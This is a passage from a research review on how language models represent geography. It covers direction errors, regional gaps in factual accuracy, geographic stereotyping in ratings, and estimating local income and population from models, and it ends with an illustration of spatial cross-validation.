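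The last three rows of the table are weak evidence of a distortion, because the "wrong" answers are correct if direction means the initial heading of the shortest route. The great circle from Portland to Toronto starts at 78°, slightly north of east. The routes from Monaco to Chicago and from Rome to Philadelphia start at about 305° and 301°, which is north-west. Fulman and colleagues scored directions as they appear on a flat map. Without these three pairs, GPT-4 gave 23 correct answers out of 40, GPT-3.5 gave 11 and Llama-2 gave 5. These scores are still well below the models' scores on the other seven pairs, but GPT-4 then has a problem only with Reno and Tijuana.

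Reversing the questions would distinguish between the two explanations. From Philadelphia, both the flat map and the great circle put Rome to the north-east, so only someone who thinks Rome is farther south would answer south-east. Tversky varied the order of the cities between students, so great-circle headings cannot account for most of the human errors.

The European pairs also don't fit the hierarchical explanation. Most of Europe is north of the United States, so a model that relied on their true relation would have correctly answered south-west. The errors look more like alignment, though Fulman and colleagues count them as hierarchical. The models may also have answered north-west whenever the direction was from Europe to America. They gave that answer all 30 times for Lisbon to New York, where it is correct.

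Some errors on the comparison pairs are probably regional. GPT-4 got New York to Quito wrong all ten times, usually answering south-east. Quito is slightly west of New York, but most of South America is to the east. GPT-3.5 never got Havana to Philadelphia right, and its usual wrong answer was north-west, the direction of most of the United States from Cuba. Neither the "misleading" nor the "straightforward" label is therefore reliable. The misleading pairs were also harder because, on average, they lay closer to a due north–south or east–west line.

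### Newer models and famous examples

These three models are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest. But the Toronto error persisted in the newer GPT-4.1. Fulman and colleagues found that GPT-4 could state the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto and still get the direction between them wrong.

*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) examines biases in reasoning about described scenes. It includes a test that changes the order in which a description mentions things, because people prefer certain things as the reference point. The test concerns how a model reads a description, not where it places real cities.

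The consistency tests of Lin and colleagues, in which GPT-4o did very well on American cities and states, could miss a hierarchical bias. Suppose a model orders places from west to east by state first, and then by city within each state. It would wrongly put every city in California west of every city in Nevada, but its answers would not contradict each other.

The most famous pairs are the least useful for testing a model, because its training data probably contain both the mistake and its correction many times. *A critical review of the allocentric spatial representation and its neural underpinnings* calls the Reno finding "widely cited and discussed", and *Cognitive Maps*, a page of online class notes for psychology students, lists both Reno and Montreal as quiz questions. GPT-3.5 gave eight correct answers about Reno and none about Memphis or Wilmington, but it could have memorised the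 Reno correction. A wrong answer is no easier to interpret, since the model could have memorised the mistake.

Less famous pairs with the same structure would avoid this. Carson City, Nevada, for example, lies north-west of Bakersfield, California. A good test would include dozens of such pairs and match each with another pair at a similar distance and angle, but where the relative positions of the states suggest the correct answer.

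### Predicting people's judgments from text

Studies of static word vectors test whether text can predict the mistakes people make about geography. When Memphis students placed American cities on a blank sheet, some of their errors also appeared in estimates based on newspaper text. Readers of Tolkien likewise gave answers close to text-based estimates. More recent experiments compare how well text and true geography predict people's answers.

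In 2022, Gatti and colleagues showed 43 Italian students pairs of names drawn from 11 well-known Italian cities, in 110 left–right arrangements, and asked which city was farther north. The researchers predicted the students' performance from the difference in true latitude, and separately from the difference in "linguistic latitude", the measure they had used for European capitals. On both measures, answers were faster and more accurate when the cities were farther apart. True latitude predicted accuracy better (an R² of 0.29, compared with 0.23), but linguistic latitude predicted response times slightly better (0.07, compared with 0.05).

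In a second experiment, 41 other students saw a blank map of Italy with a red dot and chose which of two cities it marked. True coordinates again predicted accuracy better than text did, while text better predicted response times. Text's advantage for response times was much smaller than in the first experiment, and neither set of predictors explained more than about 2% of the variation in response times.

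Gatti and colleagues conclude that language accounts for the specific distortions in people's judgments, but their evidence is indirect. Both predictors use the size of the difference between two cities and ignore its direction, so they cannot show that the same pairs are reversed in people's judgments and in the text. The researchers also fitted true and linguistic latitude in separate models because the two are strongly correlated. The results therefore show which predicts better on its own, but not whether text explains anything that true latitude doesn't.

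A later experiment addresses the second problem. Gatti, Anceresi and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing geographical judgments into spatial, temporal and linguistic components*, asked people to judge distances between cities. True distance mattered most, but linguistic information explained part of the judgments that distance did not, while temporal information did not matter. This is better evidence that people's mental maps have something in common with text, but it does not show whether people absorb associations from reading or writers put their own distorted maps into what they write.

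The widely displayed map of the London Underground distorts the network's geography by straightening the lines and evening out the distances between stations. Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2025) found in *A map of words* that linguistic data on the network match both this schematic map and the true geography. Some match with both would be expected, since the two resemble each other. It would be more telling to test whether the errors in the text-based layout shift stations towards their positions on the schematic map.

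To show that language itself can influence where people think places are, researchers need places that nobody has seen on a map. *Language statistics shape spatial processing* first found, in data on more than 40,000 cities in five European countries, that a city's location is related to both the letters in its name and its word vector. Garg's spelling baseline for probes relies on the same link between spelling and location. The researchers then asked people to locate invented but plausible names. Since these places have no true location to remember, any regular pattern in the answers would have to come from the names.

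### Why similar errors need not mean similar storage

Fulman and colleagues suggest three reasons why a language model might share people's errors: the training text repeats misconceptions, the text simplifies geography, and models follow associations even where these conflict with the map. They also assume that models have no mental maps, but their questions could not test this, because a model that itself stored geographic information hierarchically would make the same errors.

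Uncertainty could also produce these errors. If a model represents Reno's location imprecisely but reliably identifies it as being in Nevada, its best guess is the middle of the state, which is slightly east of San Diego. The model could make this error without storing places in a hierarchy or being trained on false information. This explanation is plausible because country identity accounts for much of what probes decode from activations, and state identity could play a similar role.

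GPT-4's error about Quito is weak evidence that the model does not simply copy human errors. Tversky's students mostly placed South American cities too far west, so a model that copied their error would have correctly answered south-west. GPT-4 instead put Quito too far east, in line with the continent's true position. But this is only one question, and some texts may describe South America as lying south-east of the United States.

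Separating these explanations requires control over the training text, much as the artificial maps gave psychologists control over what people had learned. Researchers could invent a set of cities, divide them into regions, and let a few cities lie on the "wrong" side of a neighbouring region, as Reno does. They could then train models on different descriptions of the same layout and ask about pairs that the text never compared directly:

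| Training text | If the model relies on regions | If the model copies errors from text |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, and names each city's region | Errors on the misleading pairs | No regular errors |
| Accurate, without regions | No regular errors | No regular errors |
| Names regions, and misstates the direction for some misleading pairs | Errors on all misleading pairs | Errors mainly involving the misdescribed cities |

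If both processes are at work, the first text would produce some errors and the third would produce more. The descriptions would have to be sparse, because a model given statements as dense and exact as those of Xia and colleagues would gain little from relying on regions.

This experiment would still not distinguish hierarchical storage from a best guess under uncertainty, since both rely on regions. Adding further accurate statements about a misplaced city could distinguish them. If the error comes from uncertainty, it should shrink as the model learns the city's position more precisely. If the model stores only relations within regions, the error should persist even when its answers about the city's neighbours in the same region become nearly perfect.

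## Differences between world regions in what models know

Models have learned less about some parts of the world than others, and they are more likely to give a typical position for a place they have learned little about. Researchers call this unevenness geographic bias, which can make a model's facts about Chad less accurate than its facts about Norway. They also use the term for two other problems. A model may rate Norwegians as more intelligent than Chadians, although no correct rating exists, or it may change its answer about who owns a disputed territory when the question is in another language. More training text about Chad might correct the facts without changing the ratings.

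### Neurons that respond to countries

Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2022), in *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*, looked for country knowledge inside GPT-2 and two small multilingual models, mGPT and BLOOM. For each country they collected 100 news sentences that mentioned it and 300 that did not, and kept the neurons in each layer that best separated the two sets. They then measured how much two countries' neurons overlapped:

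similarity = neurons in both sets / neurons in either set

Two countries that have 50 neurons each and share 10 of them have a similarity of 10/90, or 0.11. The researchers used these similarities to link the countries into a network. With English news, about half of the countries were within two links of a real neighbour. Australia, New Zealand and Canada also ended up together, so the neurons reflect shared language and history as well as distance. With the same news translated into Russian, Greek or Korean, the multilingual models' scores were less than half as high, though automatic translation errors may explain some of the drop.

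The models also generated about 112,000 sentences per test. The prompts named 67 countries equally often, but 11.5% of the people, places and organisations in the generated text were American. The ten most common countries made up a larger share of this text than of the news sentences. However, the news collection had roughly equal numbers of sentences for each country, unlike a real newspaper, so this comparison doesn't show that the models favour powerful countries more than the press does.

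### Errors in national statistics

Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, measured factual accuracy directly. They asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population and unemployment, for about 200 countries. Each model got 2,225 questions. For a stated value a and a true value b, the error is

error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

If unemployment is 5% and the model answers 4%, the error is 0.2. These were the averages over all models and statistics:

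| Countries | Average error |
|---|---|
| North America | 0.316 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.321 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.461 |
| High-income | 0.346 |
| Low-income | 0.480 |

Every model had a gap of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions. The 15 countries with the smallest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the largest were all low-income. Errors nearly tripled from one end of the country ranking to the other.

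Some of this gap probably comes from how error is measured. Suppose a poor country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and a rich one emits 10. An answer that is 0.1 tonnes too high gives an error of 0.5 for the poor country and 0.01 for the rich one. Carbon dioxide emissions were among the statistics with the largest regional gaps. Access to electricity is easier to answer for rich countries for a different reason. "100%" is right for almost all of them, so a model can give that answer without knowing anything about the country.

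The study tested one model with and without internet search. Search cut its average error from 0.416 to 0.231 and the gap between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02. Search can therefore remove most of a gap when an international body publishes the same statistic for every country.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

The models in *WorldBench* are long obsolete, but much stronger ones still show large gaps between regions. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about health and population statistics in Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, average accuracy was 49% to 50% for the two Western countries and 20% for Nigeria.

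The gap in percentage points was widest for the best models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 scored 66% to 79% on the Western questions and 28% or 29% on the Nigerian ones. From the overall averages, the other five models must have scored roughly 36% and 15%:

| Models | UK and US | Nigeria | Gap | Ratio of correct answers | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three strongest | about 72% | 28% | 44 points | 2.5 | 2.6 |
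| Other five | about 36% | 15% | 21 points | 2.4 | 1.3 |

The absolute gap in accuracy between questions about Nigeria and those about Britain and America is twice as large in the stronger models as in the weaker ones, but the ratio of correct answers is almost the same. The ratio of errors also doubles, because the stronger models make many fewer errors about Britain and America but only slightly fewer about Nigeria.

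The Nigerian score depends heavily on one survey report, which is the source for 81 of the 100 questions. A model that had memorised that report would do very well. An AI research assistant found the British and American answers, and the question writers then checked them. This method may have favoured figures that are easy to find online.

*MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gaps with a more even sample of the world. Its 46,060 questions cover distances, borders and other spatial relations in 201 countries and territories, with places drawn separately from each income group. Without outside help, all four models did better on high-income countries. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gap, 5.8 points, and an overall accuracy of 22.7%. Qwen3.5-35B had the smallest, 1.0 point, but answered only 2.0% correctly, mostly because it refused to answer. Gemini's gap was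 therefore larger in points but smaller relative to its accuracy. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* similarly found, using probes, that larger models had smaller errors on every continent, but that these errors were distributed less evenly among countries.

When Böckling and colleagues supplied the relevant facts and let the models run code, the lead of high-income countries grew to between 4.4 and 9.0 points. The models received about twice as many facts for high-income countries and still had to calculate an answer from them, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the one for internet search in *WorldBench*.

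Other audits disagree about where the gaps are:

- *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that every model it studied checked claims from the Global North more accurately than claims from the Global South.
- Truong and colleagues found that models named the right city from its coordinates 14.7% of the time in North America and 2.6% in South Asia. On distance calculations that needed no knowledge of places, regional scores were all between 74.6% and 83.3%.
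- *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) found that Llama3-70B did best on African countries when questions combined time and place, with no clear pattern by income. This may be because most African countries have a single time zone and don't change their clocks.

The kind of fact can matter more than the region. Afolabi and colleagues extended their test to all 54 African countries using the best-performing model, which scored 98% on politics, 96% on culture and 26% on statistics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture and 12% about Ethiopian culture. The two studies used different questions and models, so the 96% score doesn't show that the cultural gap has closed.

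None of these audits tested the models in *WorldBench*, so they are only indirect evidence of change since 2023. They show that a large absolute gap can persist, and even widen, as overall accuracy rises. Whether the relative gap has narrowed depends on the test and on whether the comparison uses correct answers or errors. Running the original *WorldBench* questions on current models would show much more clearly how the gap has changed.

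### How the choice of places changes the result

Suppose that a model locates 90% of well-documented towns and 20% of other towns, whatever the country. Countries A and B have 1,000 towns each. In A, 500 are well documented, and in B only 100. All of A's towns have an English Wikipedia article, but in B only the well-documented ones do. The measured gap then depends entirely on which towns the test includes:

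| Towns in the test | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all towns | 55% | 27% |
| Well-documented towns only | 90% | 90% |
| Every town with an English Wikipedia article | 55% | 90% |

A test of famous places can hide the gap between what models know about well-documented and poorly documented regions. A test built from English Wikipedia can reverse the gap, because it includes obscure towns only in the well-documented regions. Published datasets have similar problems. Gurnee and Tegmark included only places with at least 5,000 Wikipedia views, which probably makes models look better on poorly documented countries than a random sample would. *TiEBe* (2025) built more than 23,000 questions from Wikipedia's pages on notable events and found that recall rises with a country's GDP and level of human development. But it had to leave out regions with no such pages or too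 few events on them, where recall may well be worst.

An overall average can also hide gaps between regions. In *ListQA* (2026), which tests whether models can produce complete lists of facts, 78% of the questions come from North American material. Models did worst on Africa and Asia, but those continents hardly affect the average. South America was among the best regions, possibly because the test includes only its better-known subjects.

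A model can score differently on two regions it knows equally well if one region's test has harder questions. If a model answers 80% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones in every region, it will score 38% on a region whose test is 70% hard questions and 62% on one whose test is 30% hard. In the study by Böckling and colleagues, countries with detailed map data had more of the hardest question types, so the researchers reweighted the results to give every income group the same mix of question types.

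### Why models know less about some places

The most obvious cause is that facts about some regions appear less often in the training text. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that factual recall improves with model size and with how often the topic appears. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit in which less than 0.2% of the data in text, speech and video collections came from South America.

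Online prominence could still help explain the Nigerian gap, although Afolabi and colleagues conclude that it cannot. They note that the United States is far more prominent online than the United Kingdom, yet models' scores for the two countries were within a point of each other. But extra mentions may stop helping once a fact is common enough, and both countries could be past that point. Counting mentions of a country is also a crude test, because the frequency of the particular fact probably matters more. News stories from many countries name Nigeria's president, but few repeat a figure from its health survey.

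The language of the question has a separate effect. Afolabi and colleagues asked every question in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered scores by 9 points on questions about Nigeria and by 22 to 24 points on questions about the two Western countries, which the models had more knowledge about to begin with. Letting the models answer in English instead of the language of the question changed the Nigerian scores by less than 2 points, so the difficulty was not in expressing the answer. Although Pidgin has the fewest Wikipedia articles of the five languages, switching to it lowered scores by less than 3 points, probably because so much of its vocabulary is English.

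The effect of language varies between tests. In *MultiGlobeQA*, no model's unaided accuracy varied by more than 2.1 points across 17 languages, but accuracy was too low to leave much room for a difference. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that most models recalled the locations of monuments better in Western languages. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that the chatbots that scored about 98% on Russian and Arabic news questions scored between 86% and 90% on Hindi ones.

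All these experiments vary the language of the question, not the language of the training text. If the only detailed accounts of a town are in Hausa and a model was trained on little Hausa, it will lack those facts whatever language the question is in. The Nigerian results would look much the same in that case.

Ambiguous names cause a different kind of error. Truong and colleagues describe a model that took "Rye" to be the English town when the question was about the one in Australia. Models that default to the famous place get questions about its less famous namesakes wrong, and many of those namesakes are in countries where English-speaking settlers reused names from home. This is unlikely to explain the low scores for Africa and Asia. In *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, American place names were far more likely than Brazilian ones to have a namesake in the same country,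 so ambiguity should often lower scores for the United States.

### Ratings of the people who live in a place

Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, gave five models the coordinates, address and surroundings of 2,000 places and asked for ratings from 0.0 to 9.9. Ratings on measurable topics could be accurate, with a rank correlation of up to 0.89 with real temperatures. The researchers also asked how likable, attractive, moral, intelligent and hard-working the residents were. These ratings tended to be higher where infant survival, used as a stand-in for living standards, was higher. An unbiased model would refuse, give every place the same rating or answer at random.

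A rank correlation ignores the size of the differences, so a model that rated rich places 6.01 and poor ones 6.00 could still have a high one. The researchers' bias score takes size and refusals into account:

bias = rank correlation × average deviation from the mean rating × (share of questions answered)²

With a correlation of 0.6 and an average deviation of 0.5, a model that always answers scores 0.30, and one that refuses half the time scores 0.075. These were the results:

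| Model | Intelligence: correlation | Intelligence: bias score | Average bias score, five topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

A low bias score can have several causes. Averaging over the probabilities that GPT-4 Turbo gave to the possible ratings, instead of taking the likeliest one, raised its correlation for intelligence from 0.22 to 0.59, so the bias was present but too small to change most answers. Llama 2 also did worst at ranking places by temperature (0.42), so it may have seemed fair partly because it made little use of the location.

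These models are obsolete too, but the pattern persists. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) tested six decision models, which output a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text, on the same 2,000 places and five topics. All six rated poorer places lower on every topic, and the researchers found that most of this bias came from the language models that the decision models are built on.

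Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026), in *The silicon gaze*, asked GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million forced-choice questions in 2025, such as which of two countries has smarter people. All the high-income countries were in the top group for "smarter", and most African countries were in the lowest. The model refused to answer, or contradicted itself when the order of the countries changed, most often on insulting questions about individuals and least often on topics like safety and political stability. Because the format forces a choice, a slight leaning and a strong one give the same ranking. The model could also choose A over B and B over C but not A over C, so it evidently wasn't ranking countries on a single stored scale.

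Some newer models show less preference for particular regions. In *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), ten models answered 100 questions that gave no reason to choose one region over another. Scores for unjustified preference ranged from 9.5 for GPT-3.5 to 2.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But how biased a model appears can depend on the task. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) found that, of six recent models, Claude Sonnet 5 varied least by region when rating people's traits but was one of the two that varied most when making practical decisions about education, work and social life. GLM-5.2 was among the most variable on traits and the least variable on decisions.

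### Disputed territory

Questions about who owns a disputed territory often have no agreed answer, so accuracy is the wrong measure. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) studied such disputes, and Kerche and colleagues cite research showing that models answer these questions differently depending on the language used to ask them.

*These neurons control territorial claims* (Benson, 2026), an informal demonstration on a personal website, lets readers choose one of 14 neurons in the small open model Qwen3.5-4B and see how raising or lowering its activation changes which country the model names as a territory's owner. Benson picked the example prompts to make the effect visible, so they don't show how large it usually is. As with other interventions, changing random neurons would be a useful comparison. A changed answer about ownership also doesn't mean that the model places the territory in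 a different location.

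## Estimating income, population and other local statistics from language models

Household surveys and censuses are expensive, and many countries run them years apart or in only a sample of places. To fill the gaps, researchers have tried getting local statistics from language models, either by asking a model for estimates or by calculating them from its activations.

### Coordinates, addresses and nearby places

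GPT-3.5 can describe Sixth Avenue in Manhattan in detail, but it gets little from bare coordinates. Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2023), in *GeoLLM*, fine-tuned it to estimate population density from latitude and longitude alone. It then rated a point in Midtown Manhattan at 5.2 on a scale from 0.0 to 9.9, when the correct rating was 9.0. Their method, presented at ICLR in 2024, adds map data to help the model recognise the location:

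1. Write down the location's coordinates.
2. Add its address, from the neighbourhood up to the country, using the free map OpenStreetMap.
3. List the ten nearest named places within 100 km, with the distance and compass direction of each.
4. Name the statistic and its scale.
5. Fine-tune the model on prompts like this, each followed by the correct rating from a survey or census.
6. Give the model prompts for new locations and let it write the rating.

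With the full prompt, GPT-3.5 gave the Manhattan point a 9.0. For unevenly distributed statistics, the ratings are ranks, because the researchers sorted the true values into 100 groups of equal size. A 9.0 therefore means that about 90% of locations have a lower population density.

Manvi and colleagues tested nine statistics, each on 2,000 locations. The data came from the population dataset WorldPop, Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) in 48 countries, the US Census Bureau and the property company Zillow. They trained on 100 to 10,000 examples, and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 1,000 cost about $5. The score is r², the squared correlation between estimated and true ratings. Unlike R², it ignores errors of offset and scale, so estimates that are all two points too high can still score 1. These are the results with 1,000 training examples:

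| Statistic | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-7B | XGBoost | Five nearest locations | Night lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population density, world | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Household wealth, DHS | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Women's education, DHS | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Sanitation, DHS | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Women's body mass index, DHS | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
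| Population, US zip codes | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Mean income, US zip codes | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Hispanic ratio, US zip codes | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Home value, US zip codes | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.14 |

XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, received all the numbers and directions in the prompt but no other information about the places. On average, GPT-3.5 scored 0.68 and XGBoost 0.40, which is the 70% improvement the paper reports. The night-lights baseline, which used satellite images of brightness after dark, is weaker than the best satellite methods. On wealth in Africa, GPT-3.5 reached 0.72 with 10,000 training examples, compared with 0.56 to 0.71 in three earlier satellite studies that used different samples.

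The researchers also removed parts of the prompt for the world population task:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Without coordinates | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Without address | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Without nearby places | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Coordinates only | 0.22 | 0.00 |

Removing the nearby places lowered performance the most, while removing the coordinates had little effect. The place names evidently let the model use what it has learned about an area. The listed distances also give a direct indication of density. All ten places near the Manhattan point are within 1.4 km, while the ninth place listed for the Nigerian town of Manchok is almost 19 km away. But XGBoost also had these distances and scored only 0.32, so they probably explain only part of GPT-3.5's score.

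### Stated answers and activations

Fine-tuning is not the only way to get more out of a model than it gives when asked. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They compared the number the model wrote next with an estimate from a ridge probe on the activation at the last token, in layer 25 of 32. The probe never trained on regions from the same state, or the equivalent unit elsewhere, as the regions it was tested on. These are some of the rank correlations with the true values:

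| Regions | Statistic | Stated answer | Ridge probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| US counties | Population | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| US counties | Unemployment rate | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| US counties | Income per person | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| US counties | Mortgages at least 90 days overdue | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| US counties | Businesses per 100,000 people | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| German districts | School leavers qualified for university | 0.07 | 0.65 |
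| EU regions | Life expectancy | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| EU regions | Burglaries per 100,000 people | −0.43 | 0.62 |

The model's stated answers were about as good as the probe's estimates, or better, for widely quoted statistics, and much worse for obscure ones. The model gave the exact population of many counties, especially large ones, but for other statistics it kept repeating a few values. In most states with at least 50 counties, the probe ordered the counties better than the stated answers did, except by population, so its advantage did not come only from telling rich states from poor ones.

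Buckmann and colleagues conclude that models "know more than they say". But comparing the probe's estimates with the model's stated answers is not quite fair, because the probe learns from the true values for other regions and the model answers without them. A probe could learn how the number of businesses differs between rural and urban counties, then estimate that number from general information in the model about how rural a county is, even if the model had not stored the number itself.

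Another of their experiments partly answers this objection. They trained a small neural network on the true values of other statistics and the model's own stated answers for the target statistic. Without any true values for the target, the network still beat the stated answers by 7.2 percentage points on average. When they trained it only on the other statistics, it usually did worse than the stated answers, so activations apparently don't encode the values of different statistics in one common format. *Inside-Out* (2025) found a similar gap for factual questions in general. For 9% of them, a method that uses a model's internals to score answers ranked the correct answer first, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

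With only 50 training regions, the probe already beat the stated answers for nearly all the statistics. Written reasoning helped less reliably. The reasoning model QwQ-32B used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for the model it was built from, but was not consistently more accurate. It did improve on the three county statistics where the original model was worst. Reasoning models have advanced a great deal since, so this comparison may no longer hold.

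Buckmann and colleagues also trained the probe on data for the 50 states and Washington, D.C., then applied it to counties, as a researcher might if only state figures were available. For most statistics, this was more accurate than the models' stated answers, but for population the probe did worse than random on the Llama models. One possible reason is that population is a total, so county values fall far outside the range the probe learned from, whereas unemployment rates are similar in size for states and counties. This can't be the whole explanation, because the probe did well on the same task with a Phi model from Microsoft.

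### Asking about related features

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What can LLM tell us about cities?*, tried a method that doesn't require access to activations. The language model names factors that might affect the target, then rates each city on each factor from 0 to 10, and a conventional statistical model learns to predict the target from these ratings. For nitrogen dioxide in 749 European cities, GPT-4o's traffic ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with measured pollution. For ozone, the most strongly correlated factor was sunlight, at 0.62.

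Across 41 tasks, the best method depended on whether the answers were easy to find online. For American home values, asking GPT-4o directly had a tenth of the error of guessing the average, and the ratings were much less accurate. For taxi pick-ups in 256 New York zones, the direct answers had almost twice the error of guessing the average, while the ratings had 11% less error than guessing the average. The benefit of ratings may be slightly overstated, because the researchers tried several statistical models for each task and reported the best, and some tasks were small, including one with only 29 cities.

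When asked for the mining output of 245 Chinese cities, the model answered "5" or "50" for 230 of them. Li and colleagues suggest treating such placeholders, and answers that vary widely when the question is repeated, as signs that a model lacks the information. These signs are useful, but a model can be wrong without showing them. For example, Gemini gave almost the same coordinates for the column in Innsbruck every time, and they were about 300 m off.

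*GeoReg* (2025) requires even less of the model, which needs general knowledge about economies but none about the particular places. The model sorts the available measurements by whether they should rise as the target rises, fall as it rises, do either, or have no bearing on it, and it looks for interactions between them. The method then fits a linear regression constrained to follow those directions, which helps when true values exist for only a few regions.

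### Wealth in Africa and income within cities

The largest of these studies on poverty covers about 60,000 African survey clusters, each roughly a village or neighbourhood, between 1990 and 2020. Murugaboopathy, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Platonic Representations for Poverty Mapping*, gave language models the coordinates, place name and year, and had them estimate household wealth and justify the estimate. An embedding model turned the text into a vector, and ridge regression predicted the wealth index from it. On a random split, the R² scores were:

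| Source | R² |
|---|---|
| Text that an AI agent found online | 0.606 |
| Satellite images | 0.634 |
| Text from a language model's memory | 0.668 |
| Satellite images and memory | 0.765 |
| All three | 0.772 |

Combining memory with satellite images helps greatly, so the two evidently contain different information about wealth. The gain was largest in the 1990s, when usable satellite images were scarcest. Online text scored lower than memory, but the best memory result came from a larger model than the one running the search, so the scores don't show that searching is worse. For comparison, the survey *Poverty Mapping* (2026) lists a 59-country study that reached 0.55 for local clusters without a language model, though on different data. It combined satellite images, Facebook advertising data and OpenStreetMap.

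Estimates within cities are rougher. *Enhancing the Socioeconomic Understanding of Foundation Models with Urban Mobility* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.4 to rate small census areas in three American cities from their coordinates and a list of local businesses, without any examples to learn from. The rank correlation between its ratings and true income was 0.36 in Boston, 0.41 in New York and 0.54 in Chicago. Adding data on where residents travel raised these to 0.42, 0.47 and 0.56. The model found the broad rich and poor parts of each city but gave neighbouring areas similar ratings, so it missed poor blocks in rich districts.

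Abrar, Awasthi and Kurella (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?*, found a related weakness when models used neighbourhood characteristics to predict how people move around. The best model was right 43.5% of the time, compared with 58.0% for conventional methods trained on local data. The models' predictions often gave a characteristic the same effect in every city and on every kind of movement.

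Researchers have tested language models less on health. GeoLLM covered sanitation and body mass index, and Buckmann and colleagues covered life expectancy. *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) goes much further, covering vaccination, deaths from heart disease and cholera outbreaks, but it uses vectors from geospatial models, so its results are not evidence of what information language models contain.

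### Published statistics in the training data

A model trained on a census table can repeat a county's population without estimating it. This is one form of data leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches a model before the test. Leakage is harmless if the model is only used to look up published figures, but a test on those figures will overstate how accurately the model can estimate figures that nobody has collected.

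Economists have measured how strong this kind of recall can be. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4o gave past closing values of the S&P 500 share index to within 1%, but made far larger errors for dates after its training data ended. Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later dates doesn't solve the problem, according to earlier work cited in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025).

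The risk of leakage varies between datasets. US census figures and Zillow's home values are widely available online, which may be why GPT-3.5 did best on home values. Researchers must register to use the full DHS data, so a model is less likely to have memorised the wealth of a single village, though its training data may well have included published averages for the region. Murugaboopathy and colleagues looked for leakage by plotting accuracy against the survey year, and took the lack of a trend as reassuring. However, all their surveys took place long before the models' training ended, so there might also be no trend if the training data included reports on every survey.

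The safest test uses figures that did not exist when the model was trained. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this for national statistics by collecting each estimate before the official release, and a new census would make the same test possible for towns and villages. Researchers should use figures released well after the model's stated training cutoff, because *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) notes that the real cutoff often differs from the reported one. *Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out econometric conditions for using such models, argues that careful choice of model and research design can control leakage.

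### Neighbouring places and spatial cross-validation

Leakage can also occur between nearby places. *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (2025) points out that neighbouring communities share infrastructure, markets and environment. Their wealth therefore tends to be similar, so if a random split puts one village in the training set and its neighbour in the test set, a predictor can do well by copying the first village's value.

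Suppose that six villages lie along a road, two in each of three districts. The villages in a district are 5 km apart, and the districts are 50 km apart. A predictor that knows nothing about the villages copies the wealth of the nearest one in its training set:

| Village | District | True wealth | Estimate with only this village withheld | Estimate with its whole district withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
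| A | West | 20 | 24 | 50 |
| B | West | 24 | 20 | 50 |
| C | Centre | 50 | 54 | 24 |
| D | Centre | 54 | 50 | 80 |
| E | East | 80 | 84 | 54 |
| F | East | 84 | 80 | 54 |
| **R²** | | | **0.97** | **−0.24** |

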